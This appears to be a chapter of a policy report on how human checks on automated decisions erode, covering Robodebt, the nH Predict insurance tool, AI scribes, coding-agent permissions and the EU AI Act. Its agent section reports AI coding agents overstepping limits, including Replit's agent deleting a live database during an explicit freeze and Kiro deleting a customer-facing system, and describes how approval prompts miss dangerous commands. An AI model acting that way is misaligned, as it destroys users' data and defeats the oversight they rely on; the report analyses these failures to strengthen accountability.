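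The evidence that Maven's role expanded is strong, since the 2017 memo, later descriptions and reporting from 2026 cover the system at different points. Most of that expansion was deliberate. The Pentagon paid for it, and in 2025 it raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion. How closely officers examine each proposal may have changed without a deliberate decision. The public figures show them working faster, but no published study has tracked how often they reject the software's targets or how much of the underlying imagery they look at.

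### Robodebt was a decision

Australia's Robodebt scheme also removed human checks, but officials chose to remove them. It used a simple calculation, not AI. The government wanted to find people who had been overpaid welfare, which depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office held only annual totals, so the scheme divided each person's annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported.

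This calculation produces wrong results for anyone with irregular work. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other six, correctly reporting no income. The calculation spreads the earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person appears to have concealed income the whole time they were on benefits.

Staff had previously treated data mismatches as a reason to investigate, and could get payslips or other records from employers. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the calculation themselves, sometimes for work done years earlier. If they did not respond or could not find the records, the department could raise a debt from the average alone.

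Government lawyers advised in 2014 that using averages in this way was inconsistent with social security law, according to the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The government still announced the scheme as a savings measure in its 2015 budget. A partly manual version began that year and an online version in 2016, so the human checks disappeared in stages. But each stage was part of a plan that officials had written and ministers had approved.

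Complaints from recipients, press reports and court cases exposed the problem. The government stopped raising debts based on averages alone in November 2019, shortly before conceding a case in the Federal Court. In 2021, a judge approving a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people. The royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel", and the government accepted its recommendations in full or in principle.

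Robodebt was adopted deliberately and did far more documented harm than the asylum tools have, so a shift in responsibility that nobody decided on is not necessarily worse. It is harder to investigate, though. The royal commission could trace Robodebt through legal advice, budget papers and briefings to ministers. If asylum caseworkers have gradually stopped reading transcripts, there will be no such papers, and the files will record only that a caseworker decided each claim.

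## What happened in health care and health insurance?

In the United States, a tool called nH Predict forecasts how long a patient will need care after a hospital stay. The insurer's doctors are supposed to decide when payment for that care stops. In clinics, AI scribes draft the record of a visit, which the doctor is supposed to check and sign. Both tools began by supplying information. According to news reports, managers at the company behind nH Predict then set targets that required staff to keep close to its forecasts. Scribe vendors added functions, and some products now propose diagnoses, orders and billing codes.

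### How nH Predict makes a forecast

Medicare is the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. Its members can instead choose a private plan, known as Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer keeps more money when a member spends fewer days in a nursing home. A company called naviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital for several of these insurers. UnitedHealth Group, which owns the insurer UnitedHealthcare, bought naviHealth through a subsidiary in May 2020.

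Casey Ross and Bob Herman investigated nH Predict for the health news site STAT. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024), the tool uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of 6 million. It then estimates the patient's medical needs, length of stay and discharge date.

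Such a forecast is based on what happened to similar people, and any one patient may need more or less time. In an article reprinted on The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page, Ross and Herman described Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder and an allergy to pain medicine. The algorithm estimated she would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On the 17th day, her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying.

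Exactly how the tool works may stay secret. In a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, an *Order* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota requires the company to hand over documents about the tool's design and goals, but not its data, rules or source code.

### A guide with a target attached

The company has consistently described nH Predict as an aid to planning. A naviHealth spokesperson said the tool's predictions of length of stay "are estimates only", according to KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care*. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told the trade publication Becker's that staff use the tool "as a guide" to inform families and care providers (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

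Ross and Herman reported that managers treated the forecast as much more than a guide. The STAT entry in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* states that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected, and that employees who strayed from the forecasts could lose their jobs. Some employees told the reporters that the technology was replacing their medical judgement.

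A margin of 1% leaves little room for that judgement. Suppose the target applied to a coordinator's whole caseload of 20 patients, each with a forecast of 17 days. The forecasts would total 340 days, so the margin would be 3.4 days. If one patient needed four more days than forecast, the coordinator would miss the target unless another patient left earlier than forecast.

UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest answer in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). According to the filing, naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, most of whom work on continuing stays, and about 122 doctors called medical directors. A coordinator, who may be a nurse or physical therapist, can approve care but cannot deny it. If the coordinator cannot establish that care is medically necessary, a medical director reviews the case. The company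 states that only these doctors issue denials, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

The same filing describes a less visible use of the forecast. Coordinators use it to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue, although the company adds that the schedule depends on the coordinators' own clinical judgement. The date matters because a patient can lose coverage at a review. A patient reviewed on day 16 may have to leave on day 17, while a patient with the same injury and a later review stays longer.

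The forecast could therefore affect who is denied, even if the company is right that doctors make every denial without looking at it. The forecast can influence when a coordinator reviews the case, and a target can influence whether the coordinator approves more days or refers the case to a doctor. Public documents do not show how often this happened.

### What the Senate investigation found

In October 2024, the Democratic majority's staff on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *Refusal of Recovery*, a report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers based on more than 280,000 pages of company documents. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% of requests in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. For skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy, the rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company's denial rate for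 all kinds of care barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.6%.

These figures count requests for permission to enter a facility, whereas the target that STAT reported concerned how long patients stayed. The subcommittee found one document connecting nH Predict to admissions. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm made admission decisions.

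The company added in its 2026 court filing that coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of these admission reviews since May 2023, which implies that they had used it in some way before then. The denial rate did not fall afterwards, as one might have expected it to if the tool had been the main cause of the denials. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, according to a letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026). Either something else caused the denials, or staff kept habits formed while using the tool.

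The subcommittee's documents also show that in early 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a different tool, a model that sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those that needed a person. Reviewers who used it handled cases faster and denied more of them. According to the company's minutes, the extra denials came from evidence against approval that the original reviews had missed. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations notes that the document does not suggest the model took denial decisions away from clinicians. The increase in denials could be an improvement or a sign of undue influence, and only a review of the extra denials by independent doctors could show which.

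The investigation did not establish that an algorithm caused the overall rise in denials. The investigators called the denial data troubling whether the decisions came from predictive technology or from people. They recommended rules to keep such tools from unduly influencing reviewers, who might otherwise feel pressure to rubber-stamp the tools' output.

More recent federal figures raise doubts about the quality of the denials, though not about nH Predict in particular. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a report by the health department's inspector general, examined admission requests from June 2024. naviHealth handled half of the requests for skilled nursing facilities and denied 14% of them, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials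 that patients appealed.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we cannot conclude that 97% of all the denials were wrong. Across all the insurers, patients appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of the appeals. Out of every 1,000 denials, insurers reversed 171 and upheld nine, and nobody re-examined the other 820.

### Where the lawsuit stands

Families of UnitedHealthcare members sued the insurer in November 2023. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. Potter (2026) writes in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2024) accuses the company of using AI to make "meritless coverage determinations" that ignored patients' medical needs. In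 the *Joint Status Report* (2025), the company responds that medical directors, not AI, made the decisions.

Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that the suit's 90% figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that insurers reversed. Social media posts often cite the suit as proof that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but the figure covers only the denials that patients challenged, as does the inspector general's 97%.

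In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining claims are about a contract. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, so the court has to determine whether they did. The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid because their premiums covered a human review they did not get. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the company promised that people would have real authority over decisions, and the plaintiffs say those people had only formal authority.

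The court's order of March 2026 could produce better evidence than any published so far. It requires the company to provide records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators from November 2017 onward. The company started using nH Predict in July 2019, so the records could show whether coordinators' incentives changed at that point. The company must also produce documents from its internal AI review board.

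No court has yet decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. UnitedHealth Group again denied the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and pointed out that the court had not certified a class. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

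### How AI scribes took on more of the visit

Dictation software has long typed what doctors say into a microphone. An AI scribe instead listens to the whole conversation with the patient and drafts a note for the medical record. Drafting the note already involves some analysis, because the scribe has to leave out most of what people said.

Vendors have since moved into the later stages of the decision. Microsoft's Dragon Copilot, launched in March 2025, writes notes, drafts referral letters and turns spoken instructions into orders. That May, Ambience Healthcare announced a model that picks diagnosis codes from the doctor's conversation with the patient. In August, Epic, the largest US supplier of electronic health records, announced an assistant that drafts notes and prepares orders for the doctor to approve. A doctor who used to write down a diagnosis and choose a test may now find both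 already drafted.

#### Do doctors correct the drafts?

Trials of AI scribes have mostly measured time and burnout, so there is little direct evidence of how often doctors edit the draft notes. Lukac and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two scribes or to their usual methods. One scribe reduced time spent on notes by about 10% relative to the comparison group, while the other made no clear difference. Doctors reported that the drafts occasionally contained clinically significant mistakes. They could report only the mistakes they noticed, and the time saved does not show how carefully they read the drafts.

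In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested a task similar to checking an AI scribe's notes. They asked 20 doctors to answer simulated patient messages using AI drafts, and put serious errors in four of the 18 drafts. Only one doctor dealt with all four errors, and the doctors sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without editing them. Doctors may do better with a scribe's notes because they have just spoken to the patient. They may also do worse at the end of a long day, when they no longer remember each conversation clearly.

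#### Changes in billing

US doctors generally earn more for visits that their notes show to be complex. Medicare Advantage insurers also receive more money for members with more recorded illnesses. *Ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) collected early reports from health systems that had adopted AI scribes. At Riverside Health in Virginia, the number of diagnoses recorded per visit that affect such payments rose by 14%. At Texas Oncology, the average number of diagnoses in a note rose from 3.0 to 4.1. These reports had no comparison groups, and organisations with good results are more likely to publicise them.

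A more careful study, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren et al., 2026), found a smaller effect. It compared doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, who adopted a scribe with colleagues who did not. Adopters billed for about 1.8 more units of work a week, worth roughly $3,000 a year per doctor at Medicare rates. Some of the increase came from seeing slightly more patients. Insurers did not reject more of their claims.

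Higher billing may be entirely proper, since busy doctors often leave work they did out of their notes. But a scribe could produce the same increase by listing a condition that the patient mentioned and the doctor never assessed. An auditor could not tell which had happened from billing totals, and would have to compare recordings of visits with the final notes and check which diagnoses the doctor had reached before seeing the draft.

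### Targets and added functions

If STAT's reporting is right, nH Predict gained influence because managers penalised coordinators for departing from it. That was a deliberate choice rather than practical drift, even if nobody described it as giving the tool authority. The coordinators knew about the pressure, and some complained to reporters. A Swedish breast-screening trial, by contrast, openly set out which scans would need only one radiologist.

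Doctors who use AI scribes may feel no such pressure, but accepting a suggested code is still less work than changing it, as with the preselected decisions in the insurance office. The hospital may have bought the scribe to reduce typing and received the coding function in a later update, without deciding to let software propose diagnoses. This is closer to a shift without a formal decision, but the evidence is weaker. No study has followed the same doctors as their scribe gained functions and recorded what they changed in its output.

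Both organisations have a financial incentive to let the shift happen. Shorter stays save the insurer money, and additional codes earn the clinic more. Each has much more reason to look for mistakes that cost it money than for mistakes that benefit it.

### Rules that depend on what the software does

Health regulators try to base their rules on what a tool does, whatever its vendor calls it. Under a 2016 US law, software that supports a clinician's decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, so the polyp-spotting AI in the Polish colonoscopy study would not qualify. It must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

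The Food and Drug Administration explains these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. To meet the last one, a developer should describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it uses and how well it performed in testing. Software for emergencies generally does not meet this condition, because the clinician would have no time for a review. Under the 2022 version of the guidance, software counted as a device if it offered a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

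The test is useful because it requires developers to give clinicians what they need to disagree with the software. But it covers only what a clinician could review, so the software does not become a device even if a doctor accepts every suggestion without reading it. Billing functions are largely outside the agency's authority, because the same law exempts software for administrative support.

NHS England, which runs the English health service, published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025. Under the guidance, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise the conversation is probably a medical device even if it doesn't suggest a diagnosis or treatment, which many buyers might not expect. A product that only turns speech into text is unlikely to be one, because the user can easily verify the text. NHS England requires summarising products to have at least Class I registration, the lowest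 level, for which manufacturers generally assess their own products.

In February 2024, the federal agency that runs Medicare issued guidance on insurers' use of algorithms, which UnitedHealth Group (2025) quoted in a letter to the court. The guidance allows an algorithm to assist with coverage decisions but makes the insurer responsible for following the rules. For example, the agency said an insurer may consult a predicted length of stay but may not use it as the sole basis for ending care. An insurer could comply with this and still use the forecast to decide when to review a patient.

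#### California's law

California went further with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under the law, software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make that decision, and must consider the patient's own history and circumstances. An insurer's tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients, and state regulators can inspect it. Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025.

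California already required a qualified professional to make these denials, so the law mainly adds limits on software and the power to inspect it. It does not specify how long the professional must spend on a case, and a doctor's name on a denial is weak evidence of review if the doctor spent almost no time on it. In another lawsuit, patients accuse the insurer Cigna of letting its doctors deny claims in batches. According to Potter, the doctors allegedly spent about one second on each claim.

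The law probably does not cover the patients in the nH Predict case even if they live in California, because federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage. Little is known about how it has affected other patients, and no published study seems to compare denials before and after it took effect. Researchers could start with the state's records of independent medical reviews, in which outside doctors reconsider insurers' denials. If those doctors began to overturn a smaller share of comparable cases after January 2025, that would be some evidence that insurers were reviewing claims more carefully.

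## How does the shift happen with AI agents that can act?

A person's control over an AI agent depends largely on which actions the agent must get approval for. Users tend to remove some of these approval requirements, usually to save time, and each change can also apply to later work they did not have in mind. The best evidence comes from software developers, who started using agents earlier than most other workers.

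### How a user gives an agent permission

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can change files and run commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* describes how approval worked before the company changed the default in August 2026. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before editing a file or running most commands. The user could approve once or choose "Yes, don't ask again", which lasted until the end of the session for file edits and permanently within that project for a command. Users could also write a standing rule for a class of commands, or switch to a mode that skipped almost every prompt.

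Suppose a developer at the insurance company asks an agent to fix a form on the claims website. The agent asks permission 40 times in one morning to run short Python programs that test the form. All of them are harmless, so the developer writes a rule allowing any Python program. Six months later, the developer asks the agent to clear out old test claims, and it writes a Python program that deletes records from the live database. The program runs without a permission prompt because the rule covers Python. The developer never decided that the agent could delete claims, but the rule lets it do almost anything the developer's account allows, because it can run any Python program it writes.

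If a team shares its permission settings, one developer's rule also applies to colleagues who never saw the prompts. The prompts also make it easy to give up more control than the task needs. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the prompt for a single command can include an option to approve it and switch the session to automatic approval.

Granting an agent each permission only when it needs it does not solve the problem if the permission never expires. *CreepScope* (2026) uses the term "privilege creep" for access that remains usable after the last step that justified it. It replayed 12 scripted workflows, counted the permissions an agent held but did not need at each step, and added up the counts. The total averaged 26 when the agent received every permission at the start of the task, and 13 when it received each one on demand. In both cases, 13 came from permissions the agent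 kept after it no longer needed them, and only ending permissions with each step removed this excess. The workflows were artificial, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real offices.

### More automatic approval, but more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code varied with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

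Anthropic suggests that experienced users supervise differently. If they had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one and rarely needs to interrupt, but someone who has turned off the approval prompts has to watch the work and step in. This is a reasonable way to supervise, just as a manager can reasonably supervise a colleague without approving every email.

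The figures could have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Claude Code also asked about every action by default at the time, so users who changed that setting could only make it ask less often. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting than average from the start.

Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Anthropic analyzed, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and another 7% because users had enough help to continue alone. An interruption can prevent harm only if the user notices the problem in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes a coding agent that deleted the live database and backups of a company called PocketOS in about nine seconds.

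Users keep more control over the goal than over the method. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average.

That division is sensible when the method hardly matters, such as which command the agent uses to list files. But whether to repair a database or delete and rebuild it is also a choice of method, and such choices may be getting more common. Between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent operating software, which includes deploying and configuring it, rose from 14% to 21%. A user who turned off the prompts while writing code may leave them off when the agent starts work on a system customers are using.

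### Do people read the prompts?

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). They rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. When Anthropic introduced automatic checking, Resilient Cyber reported an earlier company figure of 93% for prompts. Anthropic may have calculated the two approval rates differently, so they are weak evidence of a rise.

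The 97% approval rate does not by itself show whether users read the prompts. The same users are quite willing to reject an agent's plans, but judging a plan is different from judging a prompt. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and users can compare that with what they wanted. They may also reject a good plan because reading it gave them a better idea.

An agent's command can be hard for a user to assess. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that 31 involved approval prompts that gave the user too little information. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. In 80 of the reports, the actions had been approved automatically. Some users had turned prompts off because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds in a session.

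Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to test whether people would notice a bad command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

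The decline fits the research on automation bias, but it accounts for only part of the failure. Even early in a session, about 83% of the testers approved the dangerous command, so most were not checking effectively even before a long run of harmless prompts could have made them less careful. The decline may also partly reflect differences between testers, since someone who clicks quickly would reach the fiftieth prompt sooner and might have missed the command at any point.

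The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had no code of their own to lose. Developers may be more careful with a system they will have to repair themselves. Anthropic sells the product and published the result to support a change it was making. An independent team would need to repeat the test on developers' own projects before anyone could treat 13.6% as a normal rate.

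#### What independent researchers have found

Outside research is consistent with this, though none of it measures the same thing. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing the code cannot make up for this, because an agent can delete data or read a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

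Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved agents' actions without close review more often than other developers. Their sample was not representative, and heavy users may hear about more incidents. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning people about the risks will make them read approval prompts.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by agents and decide whether to accept it. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five percentage points over time, 65% became more likely to approve and 35% less likely. The reviewers' comments suggested they were becoming habituated, not just learning how far to trust the agent. The study's strength is that it follows real reviews over time, but agents were also improving quickly, and better code needs fewer comments.

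People who are not programmers also approve actions they did not ask for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), 113 participants without a professional software background supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants who wrote their own standing rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than those who judged each action themselves or had an AI model do so. A person had explicitly approved most of the excessive actions.

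Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. How closely participants examined an agent's work depended on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. The researchers conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may reflect fatigue. In the insurance example, 40 approvals in a morning show that the developer wanted to get on with the form, but they are poor evidence of what the developer would want the agent to do to a live database.

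### How automatic approval became the default

Many users had stopped approving each action before Anthropic changed the product's default. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule for shell commands by June 2026, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad, such as one allowing any Python program. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

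In March 2026, Anthropic introduced "auto mode" for Claude Code, in which an automated check approves or blocks actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) called the existing default, under which users had to approve every file change and command, "purposefully conservative". Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on most individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user had already chosen another setting. In late October, Anthropic began extending this default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. The current documentation lists auto mode as the normal starting mode for Claude Code in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code on every plan.

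The written setting therefore followed what many users were already doing. Anthropic made the change openly and published its reasons, so this was not practical drift on the company's part. Anthropic's best argument was the tester study, in which the automated check stopped 89% of the dangerous commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but points out that the check still missed 11%.

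The new default gives more protection to users who had switched off every prompt, because it adds a check, but users who read each command carefully lose a chance to do so. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. Because the agent no longer stops at each step, they now have to notice when routine work has become high-stakes.

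Like other vendor updates, the new default can leave a customer's written rules out of date. If a small company's security policy states that developers approve every command, the August change could make the policy untrue without anyone editing it. For larger customers, Anthropic at first left the choice to administrators, promised to notify them before changing the default, and let them turn auto mode off. Such a notice at least gives administrators a chance to make a formal decision.

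### When permission outlasts its purpose

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* shows what can go wrong when nobody reconsiders an agent's permissions. The researchers searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of agent products, an "agentic" label, and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked 950 candidates against the original news reports and kept 695 in which a deployed agent had failed in its dealings with people. They sorted these into 12 types of failure, counting some incidents under several types.

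Of the 44 incidents in which a user's permission had expanded beyond its original purpose, the agent was taking the lead in 28, and a person was involved at each step in the other 16. In one of the simpler cases, Microsoft's Copilot had gained access to more than 20,000 code repositories while they were public, and it kept returning material from them after their owners had made them private or deleted them.

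The databases contain little information about how such permissions grew. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that neither database records how many actions the agent had taken since a person last gave input, or whether there was a point at which someone should have approved the action. A reader can learn that an agent had too much access, but often cannot tell whether it got that access all at once or through a year of small approvals.

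#### Breaking a limit or widening it

An agent breaking its limits is a different problem from people loosening those limits as they use it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a founder's live database during a freeze, when it had been explicitly told not to make changes. The founder had not relaxed the freeze or grown careless about it.

In the insurance example, the agent breaks no rule when it deletes the claims. The developer's rule allows it to run the program, and a log would show a series of permitted actions. The mistake lies in a permission that somebody granted months earlier for a different job. PocketOS lost its database in a similar way. The agent used an access key that someone had issued for managing internet domains, but the key also allowed it to delete the company's data.

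The remedies also differ. A freeze typed into a chat is only an instruction to the model. According to Anthropic's guide, such instructions influence what Claude tries to do, while the surrounding software enforces the permission rules. Enforcing the freeze through a permission rule would help against an agent that ignores instructions, but enforcement would not have helped the insurance developer, whose rule worked exactly as written.

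### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, is harder to classify. In December 2025, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Financial Times reported this, citing four people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*.

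The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. Changes of this kind normally required a second person's approval, but the engineers involved could make them without it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* counts the case as overextended authority because the agent inherited both an engineer's elevated access and "the engineer's place in a governance process". The approval rule therefore did not ensure that anyone had considered this deletion.

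Amazon blames the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and denies that AI caused it. It argues that any developer tool or manual change could have led to the same result. The outage affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". It also said that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action.

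The newspaper reported a second outage involving an AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

In both accounts of the December outage, the agent could do more than anyone had intended because it had the engineer's broad access. As Amazon rightly says, an engineer with the same access could have deleted the system by hand, but the engineer would first have had to choose to delete it and might have hesitated. Giving broad access to an agent that may treat every permitted action as an option is more dangerous than giving it to a person who rarely has reason to use all of it.

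Whether the agent "bypassed" the two-person rule, as *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* puts it, is less clear. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage, so it may not have enforced the rule at the time. If so, Kiro did not break a limit, because people normally followed the rule but the software did not require it.

The public evidence also doesn't show a gradual shift. The agent received the engineer's access all at once, when the engineer put it to work. Over the preceding months, engineers may have become used to letting Kiro run without supervision, but Amazon has not published its internal review, which might show whether they had. In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. An organisation could use these to give an agent less access than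 the engineer who runs it has.

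## Why do accountability rules fail to notice the change?

Accountability rules often miss the change because they apply to things it doesn't alter. The vendor's description of the tool, the procedure that names a person as the decision-maker, the agency's own classification and the signature on the file can all look the same after staff stop reading the documents. Some laws do take account of how people use a tool, but a regulator or court usually looks into it only after somebody complains or sues.

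### Rules that depend on a declared purpose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. The provider, the company that develops or sells such a system, must manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must assign competent people to oversee it. Many systems are high-risk because their use is on a list covering eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and essential public services. The list includes assessing whether someone is eligible for public benefits.

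Whether a system falls under the list depends on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that use is what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission explains its interpretation in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A provider has to classify its system before putting it on the market, when there may be no users to observe.

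This is a sensible way to regulate a product, because a company needs to know its duties before it starts selling and cannot watch how every customer's staff behave. The draft also makes it harder to avoid the rules with a misleading description. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not help a provider whose advertising promotes a high-risk use. A general-purpose system can count as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

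But an honest description can become incomplete. Everything in the vendor's documents was still true after the housing office's caseworkers began reading the summaries instead of the files, but the documents didn't cover this new use.

#### The four exemptions

A provider can exempt a system on the list if the system meets at least one of the four conditions in Article 6(3) of the Act, on the reasoning that such a system does not normally have a material influence on the decision.

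One condition covers narrow procedural tasks, such as sorting school applications by grade level or marking duplicate documents. Another covers improvements to a person's finished work, such as flagging contradictions in a completed report. A system may also compare finished decisions with earlier ones, for example to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, provided it does not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. The last condition covers tasks that prepare for an assessment, such as indexing and searching.

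The preparatory exemption matters most for tools that gather information. The European Commission would apply it to a tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant law and internal guidance, because that information is general, but not to one that recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case. The exemption for narrowly procedural tasks doesn't cover tools that rank or score cases, or that label documents "useful" or "less useful" for the person assessing them. No exemption covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or economic situation.

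On this reading, the housing tool very probably became high-risk when the update added a suggested outcome. The original summaries are harder to classify. A vendor could argue that the tool only processed documents in preparation for the caseworker's assessment. A regulator could answer that choosing which facts to include in a summary is already part of assessing the case.

The vendor makes this judgement first. It has to document its reasons and register the exempt system in an EU database. National authorities can review the classification and fine a vendor that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

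A vendor that adds recommendations to a summarising tool has a clear occasion to reconsider the tool's exemption, but no such occasion arises when caseworkers come to rely more heavily on software that hasn't changed.

#### Why adding a person does not change the classification

Under the draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system off the high-risk list, even if the provider requires it and a person makes the final decision. Organisations often defend a tool by pointing to that person, but the person's role matters only as evidence for one of the exemptions, for example that the tool's task is preparatory. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, counts this among the draft's most significant clarifications.

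The draft also covers organisations that split a process between several tools. If the tools' combined output materially influences a decision about an individual, the Commission would treat them as one system, even if some of them would be exempt on their own. It would do the same for AI agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose.

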